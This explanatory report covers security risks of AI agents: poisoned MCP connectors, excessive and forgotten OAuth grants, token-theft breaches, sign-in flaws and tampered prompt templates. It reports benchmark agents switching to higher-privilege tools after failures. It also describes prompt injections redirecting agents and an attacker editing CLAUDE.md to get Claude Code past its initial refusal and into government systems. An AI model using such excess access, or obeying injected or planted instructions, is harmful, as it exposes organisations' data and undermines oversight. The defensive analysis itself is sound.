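Glow Labs found four serious flaws that an attacker can use in these old connectors, though the connectors are not poisoned. The worst is in a connector that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent run any program on the computer under the permission the developer gave for browsing. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used this flaw. The maintainers replied that they had archived the project in May 2025 and would not repair it, though they would consider adding a warning on npm. The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have still been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Removing them would be difficult, because npm lets owners withdraw a package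 only if it has few downloads, a single owner and no other public packages that depend on it. The old GitHub connector, for example, has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in one week.

An agent working from memory can also try to install a package that has never existed, because models sometimes invent plausible names when they write code. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* warns that attackers can register those names and wait for agents to install them. A malicious connector could be installed this way.

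### How common are poisoned connectors?

*Plug and Pray*, the largest recent study, covers 542,207 open-source components that OX Security analysed between July and October 2026. They came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The study's percentages are easy to misread because several describe only the components that OX had already flagged as suspicious. The table gives the figures for MCP servers as Infosecurity Magazine reports them.

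| Finding about MCP servers | Figure | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Contained prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged servers |
| Ran code during installation or import | 16% | Flagged servers |
| Malicious in the first version OX observed | 82% | Not stated, but plausible only for flagged servers |
| Had an owner OX could identify | 70% | Not stated whether all or flagged |
| Ran on the publisher's own machines | 67% | Not stated whether all or flagged |

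Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many MCP servers were in the sample or how many of them OX flagged, so readers can't calculate an overall rate from its article or conclude that 22% of MCP servers are poisoned. A flagged server is also only suspicious until somebody confirms what it does.

The figures are more useful for comparing kinds of attack. Among flagged servers, hostile text was somewhat more common than code that runs on installation. The gap was wider among agent skills, where 26% contained hostile text, none contained code that runs on installation, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

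Judging by the 82% figure, connectors that turn malicious in a later release, as postmark-mcp did, are probably the minority. Comparing each release with the previous one would catch these but miss connectors that were malicious from the start, because they have no clean version to compare against. However, OX could report only the first version it observed, and a server may have had clean releases before July.

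Other studies report a percentage of all the items they examined, but they count more than poisoning. Snyk scanned a large collection of agent skills and found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of them, or 534 skills. Those problems include malware and prompt injection, but also passwords that a careless author left in the file. For connectors, Infosecurity Magazine cites a June 2025 analysis by Backslash Security of 7,000 MCP servers, which found severe flaws such as unchecked input and excessive permissions in around 70, or 1%. Servers built by honest developers can have these flaws, so the 1% isn't the share of servers that are poisoned either.

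## Why do agents hold more access than their tasks need?

A connector needs someone's approval before it can open a company's mailbox. Its access depends on what its developer requested, which permissions the mail service offers and how long the approval lasts, and only loosely on the task. An agent's excess access is whatever it has been granted beyond what the task needs.

### How an OAuth grant works

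At the coffee-machine company, the administrator clicks "connect mailbox" in the agent's settings. The connector sends her browser to the mail provider's website, along with the connector's identifier, a return address and the scopes it requests. She logs in there, so the connector never receives her password.

The provider then shows a consent screen, which names the application and gives a short description of each scope, such as "read your mail". The connector's developer chose these scopes, probably before this company became a customer. Some providers let the user untick individual scopes, but often she can only accept them all or cancel.

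When she accepts, the provider sends her browser back to the return address with an authorization code, a short-lived string that works once. The connector sends the code directly to the provider, along with a secret or one-time proof that only the connector holds, and receives an access token. This keeps the token out of the browser, where it could leak through the history or a log. Someone who steals only the code normally can't exchange it for a token, because they lack the secret or proof.

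Access tokens often expire after about an hour, but a connector with a refresh token can fetch new ones without another consent screen, so an agent can keep its access for months after a user approves it once.

The user or an administrator revokes the grant by removing the application from the account's list of connected apps, and the provider then stops accepting the refresh token. An access token already issued may keep working until it expires, because some services check only its signature and expiry date. Cancelling a subscription or no longer using the agent does not necessarily revoke the grant.

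The provider never learns during this exchange what anyone will ask the agent to do.

### Where the excess comes from

Services offer permissions in fixed bundles, and the one a developer picks may allow far more than the job needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older kind of access token. The user creates this token by hand, but it carries scopes as an OAuth token does, and its "repo" scope covers every repository the user can open. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but the token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the scope covers.

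A newer type of token, limited to reading one repository, would have prevented an attack like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub. But the user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires changing code, and then to work in a different repository. Developers who can't predict the tasks tend to request enough access for all of them, so even the simplest task runs with the access needed for the most demanding one.

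The habit of granting more access than needed is older than AI agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

Administrators can also approve access for a whole organisation at once. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Microsoft 365. A delegated permission lets an application act for a signed-in user, but only on what that user can access. An application permission works without any user and can cover every mailbox or file in the organisation, so it typically requires an administrator's consent. Permissions that differ widely in scope can have very similar names. "User.Read" gives access to the signed-in user's profile, while "User.Read.All" gives access to everyone's.

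The administrator may have little information about an app and its permissions. Longo and colleagues collected data on more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 applications but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. When they installed the Wikipedia app through Microsoft Teams, they saw some information about its permissions, but the installation screens in Word and the Microsoft Marketplace showed none.

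They also found many applications that requested company-wide access, such as permission to read and change the whole staff directory, without a clear need for it. They compared each application with others that had a similar purpose, which can't detect excess access shared by a whole group. The study covers business applications in general, but connectors for AI agents request access from the same list of permissions.

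### Access that nobody removes

Many grants have no end date. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) reports on data that the security company Nudge Security gathered from its customers. Employees' OAuth grants to AI tools stayed in place until someone revoked them, often long after the employee had stopped using the tool. An agent that runs on its creator's access may also keep that access after the creator changes roles.

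An agent whose work has ended needs no access, so any access it keeps is excess. Arrakis Security looked for such agents in a 12-week survey of thousands of agents in its customers' live systems, published in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days and 44% had not run in 180 days, but they still had their credentials and connections.

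The 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect, because an agent that prepares a quarterly report can easily go 60 days without running. But the survey does not show how common forgotten agents are in general. It covers only Arrakis's customers, who may differ from other companies, and Arrakis, as a security vendor, benefits from alarming results.

Arrakis also found that 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were stored in the agents' own configurations. A thief who copied one could use it until someone revoked it.

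Another 22.9%, possibly including some of the same agents, had at least one unsecured trigger. A trigger starts an agent. One common kind is a webhook, a web address that starts the agent when another program sends it a message. A secure webhook verifies the sender by checking a signature on the message. Without that check, anyone who knows the address may be able to start the agent. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook that outsiders could reach, so a stranger could restart them with their old access.

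The survey's finding that 82% of agents had at least one "exposure" is less informative, because it may mostly reflect one missing control. Seventy percent of the agents had a connection that Arrakis classed as sensitive, and 99.4% of those had no verified software checking the data that left through it. If Arrakis counted each of these as an exposure, the missing check alone would account for about 70 of the 82 percentage points.

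Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, says nobody removes an unused agent's access because in most companies nobody owns the agent. Companies also leave access in place because they fear breaking something. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* describes a survey of over 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. It found that 92% of organisations did not replace their automated accounts' credentials every 90 days, because they feared the accounts would stop working.

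That fear has some basis. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) covers a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms, conducted by 1Password, which sells credential management software. One network administrator described a major outage caused by an agent with an expired credential. The outage took a long time to trace because the company kept almost no records of what its automated accounts did. In the same survey, 40% of developers said they gave agents persistent access. An expiry date limits how long excess access lasts, but somebody has to know which agents still need their access.

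### "Send this invoice to Ana"

Suppose the administrator has removed every old grant and chosen the narrowest scope that lets the office agent send mail, such as Microsoft's "Mail.Send". A clerk gives the agent an invoice to email to Ana, who owns a café.

| | What the task needs | What the scope allows |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Send mail | Send mail |
| Recipient | Ana | Anyone |
| Content | One invoice | Any text or attachment |
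| Number of messages | One | As many as the mail system accepts |
| Time | Now | Until the grant ends |

Only the first row matches. If a prompt injection changes the recipient to a stranger, the mail system still sends the message. With the application version of "Mail.Send", the agent could by default also send mail as anyone at the company.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes agents' excess access to the way OAuth defines permissions. A scope covers a type of action, such as transferring money, while a task usually calls for a specific action, such as transferring $100 to Bob. The researchers simulated calls that kept the type of action but changed the amount or the recipient, and scope-based authorisation allowed every one. A bank could implement OAuth perfectly and get the same result, because a scope covers only the type of action.

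Finer scopes can't fully solve the problem. If the coffee-machine company has 2,000 customers and 10,000 invoices, it would need 20 million scopes to cover every pairing of customer and invoice, and many more to cover amounts of money. Some values also aren't known when the user gives permission. Sharma and colleagues use the example of paying a quarter of a bank balance, where the agent must first look up the balance.

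A fixed limit reduces an agent's excess access but doesn't eliminate it. If a bank caps an agent's payments at $500 and the user asks the agent to pay $100, the cap still allows a payment of $499. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests can include exact details such as the recipient and the amount, but each new payment then needs its own approval. Users who have to check a stream of such requests tend to turn on automatic approval. Sharma and colleagues propose authorising the user's task instead, with each service checking that the agent's calls follow from it.

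Some services can already limit a grant to particular objects. Microsoft lets the owner of two Teams groups give an application access to only one of them, and GitHub lets users limit its newer tokens to chosen repositories. These limits work well for things that exist before the task and stay the same between tasks. They are much less useful for recipients and amounts, which often become known only when the user makes a request.

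### Is there always a smallest sufficient scope?

Administrators often hear that they should choose the smallest scope that does the job, which assumes that a smallest one exists. In October 2026, Xu checked this assumption in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using the authorisation tables that Google publishes for 517 APIs, the interfaces through which programs use its services. The tables list 23,852 methods, or individual operations, and the scopes that permit each one. For 46% of the methods, Google lists more than one scope, any of which is enough.

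Xu compared scopes by the methods they permit. Scope s is smaller than scope t if t permits every method that s permits and at least one more. A grant can combine several scopes, and it is sufficient if together they permit every method in the task. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant permits only some of the same methods. Two minimal grants may each permit a method the other does not, in which case neither is smaller.

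For example, an agent can read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with the scope "bigquery", which permits 286 methods across 10 services. Another sufficient scope, "cloud-platform.read-only", permits 565 methods across 27 services. By Xu's count, 144 of the first scope's methods can change something, compared with 61 of the second's. An administrator mainly worried about leaks might choose the first because it gives access to fewer services, while one worried about damage might choose the second.

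Xu found no single smallest grant for 3.2% of the 2,822 Google tasks built around particular types of resource. For Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, the share was 29.8% to 33.3%, depending on the type of permission. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' tables, so these percentages describe the permission systems, not how often working agents encounter the problem.

Minimal grants for the same task can differ widely in how many operations they permit. One minimal grant for editing a message in Microsoft Teams permits 6 operations, while another permits 265. Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists of sufficient grants for Microsoft tasks. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the one that permitted the fewest operations in only 74.1%. A test that checks only whether the grant is minimal would not detect when a model chose a broader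 grant than it needed to.

About 97% of the Google tasks had a single smallest grant, but even the smallest grant can allow more than the task needs. For example, listing a user's Google Analytics account summaries takes one method, while the two minimal scopes for it permit 73 and 148, so either scope grants at least 72 methods the task doesn't need. Counting methods doesn't reveal the excess in Ana's case, because the agent would use the same method to send the invoice to a stranger.

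### Do agents use the extra access?

Excess access would matter less if agents used it only when they had to. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios without an attacker. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools, any of which can do the task alone. Three of the tools have higher privileges than the other three. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files.

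The researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, with errors such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege tools. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

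Failures made agents much more likely to choose a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 cases, but switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 cases and after trying two in 35 cases. Ordinary safety training did not reliably prevent this behaviour. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, it refused many more of them, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

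Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated all 544 scenarios from the original study with eight models in October 2026. Three models had over-privileged tool selection rates above 30%. When two of these, both small Qwen models, were run without the artificial tool errors, their rates fell from 56.6% to 8.1% and from 63.4% to 6.1%. The original result therefore mostly shows how agents behave when their tools fail, which is less alarming than a general preference for powerful tools. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.9%, far below the 55.9% in the original study, so the figure for any one model may depend heavily on the test setup.

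The benchmark is too lenient in another respect. Every lower-privilege tool worked on the second attempt, but an agent that tried each one only once and then switched to a higher-privilege tool was not counted. In the repeat study, Kimi K2.5 had an official rate of 18.0%, but it used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 7.9%, but it completed just 19.9% of the tasks. In most of the others, it stopped after three errors and reported the failure. Many users would prefer that to unnecessary use of administrator access, though they would still have to finish the job themselves. Neither study included the newest models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

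In the 1Password survey covered by Help Net Security, someone who runs IT operations at a mid-sized company described an agent that took data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad. No attacker was involved, but the error made the company's reports inaccurate, and staff needed some time to find the cause.

### The case for broad grants

Broad grants are convenient. An agent with narrow access will eventually meet a task it can't complete, and must then wait for somebody to approve more. The delay is worse at night, when there may be nobody working who can approve the request. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that narrow grants shift work onto users, who are likely to approve large increases in access to get on with the job. They cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

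The 93% approval rate could be a reason to grant broad access, since prompts that people almost always approve take time and block very little. But it also suggests that a company can't rely on prompts to stop an attack, so the limits of the original grant matter more. The rate doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been reasonable.

A better argument for broad access is that an agent's tasks can be unpredictable, especially for coding agents and general assistants. This argument is weak for the office agent, which performs the same few operations whatever problem a customer writes about.

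Even an agent with varied work doesn't need all its access from the start. The Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends beginning with a small set of scopes and requesting more as the work requires. Xu simulated this approach with 23,448 workflows of two to eight steps, each within a single Google API. Taking the narrowest sufficient grant at every step led to the smallest grant for the entire workflow at least 98.8% of the time, so asking in stages added very little excess access. The simulation did not include people, so it didn't test how many requests for access a user would tolerate.

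Neither argument justifies leaving access with an agent that no longer has any work. If the company needs the agent again, an employee can approve a new grant in a minute or two. The exception is an agent that runs unattended once or twice a year, because if the company removed its access, it might fail without anyone noticing.

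## What happens when an AI tool's OAuth tokens are stolen?

A thief who has the office agent's access token can call the mail provider directly, without misleading the model or even running it. The provider usually requires no password or second factor, because the administrator completed the login when she approved the grant. It also records the thief's requests as the agent's.

A thief can use a stolen access token until it expires or somebody revokes it, and can use a stolen refresh token to get new ones. Many services accept a refresh token only together with the connector's client secret, but someone who breaks into the developer's servers may find both there. Changing the mailbox password may not end the access, because some services leave existing grants in place.

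Online AI products often keep their customers' OAuth tokens on their own servers, so one break-in can give an attacker access to hundreds of customers' accounts.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

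Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the attacker had used Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company stored its program code, between March and June 2025. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker downloaded code and added a guest user, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud (AWS) environment and took customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) attributes the move from GitHub to AWS to deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. It adds that most customers probably saw Drift as just an approved app within Salesforce, although the safety of their records now also depended on Salesloft's cloud.

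*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what the attacker did with the tokens. The thefts from Salesforce began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. In one sequence of queries, the attacker counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Other queries retrieved details of active users and up to 10,000 cases.

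Google's researchers believe the attacker mainly wanted to collect credentials. After copying the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases can contain such credentials because people asking for help sometimes paste in a password or key. The attacker deleted the query jobs, but the logs remained, so customers could still check them for signs of theft.

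On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft incorrectly indicated at the time that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for the Drift Email feature and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, nearly three weeks after the attacker had used them, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

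Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* on 27 August that it had disabled the Drift connection. A day later, it announced that it had disabled all other Salesloft integrations as a precaution. Salesforce said the incident did not stem from a vulnerability in its core platform, and Google agreed. The platform received valid tokens and answered the requests that came with them, as its developers intended.

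Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. It also replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) had to revoke each key themselves.

Google's published account doesn't give the number of victims, but the company told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The true number could lie well between these figures, because some of the potentially affected organisations may have lost nothing and some victims may not have come forward. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, was one of the confirmed victims. Its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application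 Incident Response* (2025) says that the attacker mostly obtained business contact details, internal sales account data and basic information about customers' cases.

The attackers did not need to manipulate Drift's language model, and the same theft could have happened at a company whose product contained no AI. The breach is strong evidence that storing many customers' tokens in one place is dangerous, but it does not show how easily an agent can be misled.

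### Context.ai and Vercel

Context.ai, a small AI company, released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Its agents could build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let them act in other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a customer, but its Google Workspace settings apparently let an employee grant such broad access.

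In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It concluded only in April, after receiving information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The shutdown would not have cancelled a copied token, because Google decides whether to accept it.

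Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include passwords and keys. The decrypted variables were ones that customers had not marked as sensitive, a mark that prevents anyone from reading the value later.

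Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts, but gave no total. Its wider search also found some compromised customer accounts that seemed unrelated to the incident. Vercel publishes software packages that other developers use, and an attacker who altered one could have reached far more companies. Vercel found no evidence of tampering after working with GitHub, Microsoft and others. It closed the incident on 16 October.

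The two companies agree that the attack came through Context.ai and reached Vercel through an employee's Google account. Context.ai is more cautious about the token, saying that the intruder "likely" took users' tokens and "appears" to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel's bulletin doesn't explain how the intruder went from access through an OAuth grant to control of the account, or from that account to the employee's Vercel login. Someone who can read a person's email can often reset their other passwords, but there is no evidence that this happened.

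Other details come from outside the two companies. Trend Micro, which sells security products, traces the intrusion to a Lumma Stealer infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. Lumma Stealer is a program that steals passwords and other credentials. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million. The claim is weak evidence, because a seller has good reason to exaggerate and anyone can use a well-known group's name.

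Vercel warned that the compromise of Context.ai's app could affect hundreds of users at many organisations, and published the app's identifier so other administrators could check for it.

### How a connector can steal credentials during sign-in

In both incidents, the attacker broke into a company that stored tokens. A hostile connector can instead steal the credentials as a user signs in. In September 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP Python SDK, a package for building MCP clients and servers, disclosed a flaw that allowed this.

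A stolen authorization code is normally useless without the client's secret or one-time proof. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how a flaw in the SDK could give an attacker all three.

Suppose an attacker controls the office agent's ticket connector, and the agent's host was built with an affected version. When the host connects, its client requests login details from the connector's server. The server returns details that name the company's real login service but give the attacker's address for the final exchange. The administrator signs in on the genuine page, so nothing looks wrong to her. The client then sends the authorization code, the proof and the client secret to the attacker, who can exchange them at the real service for a valid token.

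The client should have checked the issuer, meaning the identity of the login service. Fixed versions of the client determine the expected issuer before fetching the login details, and reject details that name a different one.

Duende Software (2026), which sells login software, describes a related protection that MCP now encourages, in which the login service identifies itself in its reply. This guards against a "mix-up attack", which is possible when a client uses several login services and an attacker controls one of them. Agents are natural targets because each of their connectors may use a different login service.

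The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. The maintainers fixed it in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. They rated its severity 7.5 (high) for the two sign-in methods that run without a person, and 6.5 for the interactive method, where someone must start the sign-in. As of 29 September, it had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw. An application is at risk only if it uses the package as a client over the internet, has credentials for a real login service and can connect to a server that the application's owner doesn't fully control.

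Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, completed the whole exchange in a test and obtained a token with all the permissions the application had been granted. The test shows the attack works, but not that anyone has used it against a real victim.

Installing the new version isn't always enough. For the two methods that run without a person, the developer must also name the login service the credentials belong to, or the client will still follow the connector's directions. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. A company whose client may already have connected to an untrusted server should also change its client secret and revoke its tokens.

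The underlying weakness was public long before the fix. Early in 2026, a researcher who writes as felixbillieres reported a closely related attack to Anthropic, which confirmed it was viable but closed the report as a duplicate of an issue already under public discussion. There was no patch then, and the new checks did not arrive until 7 September.

Attackers can also steal tokens from coding agents. The security company Mitiga demonstrated this with Claude Code in 2026, SecurityWeek reports. Anthropic replied within two days that the problem was out of scope, essentially because the user had already consented to what might happen next.

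### Confusion between connected tools

Many agent developers don't want to manage OAuth tokens themselves, so they use a token manager, a service that stores the tokens and makes them available when an agent needs them. Each stored token should belong to one combination of user, agent and tool. *Back to the Future* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the Black Hat USA security conference, describes 16 cases in which a token manager or a similar platform could mix up these combinations. Nine were confused-deputy flaws, in which the platform used its authority for the wrong agent or tool.

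Three of the nine arose because the platform used the same client ID, the identifier a service uses to recognise an application, for every agent. Suppose a clerk lets a trustworthy scheduling agent use her Dropbox files. A malicious agent on the same platform later starts its own sign-in. Because the client ID matches an application the clerk has already approved, Dropbox may grant access without asking her again. The platform then stores the new token for the malicious agent.

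The other six mixed up tools as well as agents. The attacker builds an agent on the platform, adds a malicious tool to it and sends the victim a link that starts a sign-in for that tool. The link leads to a genuine login service, which returns a genuine authorization code. Because the platform treats the code as belonging to the attacker's tool, it sends the code to an address the attacker chose. In the Python flaw, the client made the same basic mistake of sending a valid code to the wrong place.

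The researchers demonstrated this attack in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. The victim's agent accepted only users from the victim's organisation, so the attacker could not log in directly. After the victim clicked one link, the attacker obtained a code, exchanged it for a token and entered the agent as the victim. The attacker could then use the data, tools and permissions the victim had there. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and fixed it.

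Vendors had fixed four of the nine confused-deputy flaws by the time of the talk, based on a count of the researchers' results. The recommended fix is to give each agent its own client ID and each tool in each agent its own return address, which the platform checks when an authorization code arrives. Users can do little to protect themselves, because the login page is real and they may not know that a token manager is involved.

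In five of the remaining cases, the attack was simpler. An attacker started a sign-in and sent the link to a victim, and when the victim completed it, the platform stored the victim's token under the attacker's account. The standard defence is to check that the same person starts and finishes the sign-in. A poorly built version of this check caused the last two flaws, because it could forward the victim's code to an address the attacker supplied.

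MCP servers can have similar problems. *When MCP Meets OAuth*, by the security vendor Obsidian Security, reports that flaws in remote servers run by several well-known organisations let an attacker take over an account after one click. Obsidian blames a common design in which a server uses the same client ID with the service behind it for every MCP client.

### Would narrower scopes have reduced the losses?

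Narrower scopes would probably have made the most difference at Vercel. A tool that builds slides and spreadsheets needs access to some documents, and "Allow All" went far beyond that. An attacker with a token for a few files could have read those files but would probably have had much more trouble taking over the account, although it is unclear how the attacker got from the token to the account. Revoking tokens sooner might also have worked. Context.ai knew about the intruder in March and could have revoked every token in the affected environment without waiting for proof of theft, but this would have helped only if the attacker had not yet used the token against Vercel.

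In the Drift breach, narrower access would have protected some records but not others. Most customers' chat agents probably didn't need thousands of support cases, which were among the most likely places to find credentials. But an agent that talks to potential buyers plausibly needs contacts and sales accounts, so a company that had withheld its cases could still have lost its contacts.

The main remedy for those contacts was to end the access sooner. Twelve days passed between the first known theft and the revocation on 20 August, so revoking the tokens after two or three days might have spared companies the attacker had not yet reached. Shorter-lived access tokens alone would probably have helped little, because the attacker also had refresh tokens and an hour is long enough to export thousands of records.

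Some companies had never granted the access, or had already removed it. The security company Sophos used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which Sophos (2025) says significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

Restricting the tokens to certain IP addresses might have stopped the attacker, whatever the tokens' scope or lifetime. Drift sent its requests from a known set of addresses, and Clari/Salesloft told its partners to treat any use of Drift's tokens from other addresses as suspect. If Salesforce had automatically rejected those suspect requests, the attacker would have had to send them through Drift's servers.

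With the sign-in flaws, the attacker obtains a new token instead of copying an old one. With the Python flaw, the attacker may also have a client secret that works until somebody changes it. For methods that don't involve a user, that secret can be enough to request more tokens. Short token lifetimes therefore offer little protection, but narrow scopes still restrict what each new token can reach.

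## How can a manipulated prompt template redirect an agent?

An attacker without a stolen token or control of a connector may still be able to use an agent's access by changing the agent's instructions. A model trained to reject odd requests in a customer's email has much less basis for rejecting text that appears where its genuine instructions normally do.

What the attacker needs depends on where the template is. Changing a stored system prompt usually requires write access to a database. Planting an instruction file requires a way to put a file on the victim's machine, and changing a prompt built into a program requires a way to change that program. An attack through a chat template requires the victim to download a model that the attacker has repackaged.

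### Stored system prompts and the Lilli test

Many companies keep the system prompt in a database so that staff can reword it without releasing new software. Anyone who can write to that part of the database can edit the prompt, even if the company intended only a few administrators to do so. That includes an attacker who finds a flaw in a program with that access. The software reads the stored text when it builds a prompt, so one change soon affects every user and lasts until somebody replaces the text.

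The consulting firm McKinsey stored the system prompts for its internal AI platform, Lilli, in this way. Employees use Lilli to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, had its AI agent look for weaknesses in Lilli. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no login or human help, but within two hours it could read and change the entire production database.

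The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts requests. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those saved users' searches to a database. The program took the usual precaution of sending the search text separately from the database command, but it pasted the field names that came with each search directly into the command. Anyone could therefore make the database run code by putting it in a field name. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the oldest kinds in web software.

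CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's prompts with one database command in one web request. The attacker might then have skewed Lilli's financial advice, removed its rules about what to refuse, or made it put confidential details into answers that consultants would copy into clients' documents. CodeWall did not rewrite any prompts, and says it limited its testing to confirming each flaw and its impact. The test is therefore evidence about access to the prompts, but it doesn't show how Lilli would have behaved with a different prompt or how soon a consultant would have noticed the change.

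CodeWall reported the flaw to McKinsey on 1 March and says McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours, but found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data or clients' confidential information.

This seems hard to reconcile with CodeWall's report of 46.5 million accessible chat messages and 728,000 files. A personal commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, points out that CodeWall doesn't clearly separate the data its agent could have reached from the data it opened. The figures may be counts of database rows, in which case both companies could be right. CodeWall says live data came back, including an employee's identifier, but that isn't client data.

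According to the commentary, CodeWall's post also gives too little technical detail to support the claim of full read and write access within two hours. Rewriting the prompts would have required write access. McKinsey confirmed that there was a vulnerability, but that does not establish that an outsider could have changed Lilli's instructions.

### Would a rewritten prompt leave no trace?

CodeWall claims that, unlike a compromised server, "a modified prompt leaves no log trail". An investigator may find altered program files or unfamiliar programs running on a compromised server. Rewriting a prompt in a database would leave neither of these signs.

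Other records may exist. A database with audit logging turned on records who changed which entry and when. The web server may also log the request that carried the attacker's command, although many servers don't log the contents of requests. CodeWall's agent needed fifteen attempts to work out the structure of the database command from error messages, and repeated errors of that kind can also appear in logs. Even without logs, comparing the current prompt with the original in an old backup would reveal the change, though not who made it.

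The commentary calls CodeWall's claim "too absolute" for similar reasons. Whether anyone could detect the change depends on how the company has set up its database logs, version history and monitoring. CodeWall's post doesn't describe McKinsey's logging, so the claim is unproven even for Lilli.

A narrower version of the claim is reasonable. Colleagues normally review software changes before release, and a version control system keeps the old text. Editing a prompt directly in the database bypasses both. If a company keeps no history of its prompts and doesn't log database changes, the first sign of tampering might be an odd answer, and a carefully worded prompt might not produce any obviously odd answers.

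### Instruction files

Coding agents read an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, for guidance on a project, for example how to run its tests. Any person or program that can save a file in the project's folder can supply one, including the developer, colleagues who share the project, other software on the machine and, for some folders, websites. The file stays in effect until someone edits or removes it.

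A single edit can influence many sessions. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* describes a case from a 2026 report by the security company Check Point, in which one attacker broke into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies using Claude Code. The agent refused at first. The attacker then added instructions for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its security) to CLAUDE.md, and every later session picked them up automatically. This attacker was redirecting an agent on their own machine, but an agent on a victim's machine reads the file the same way.

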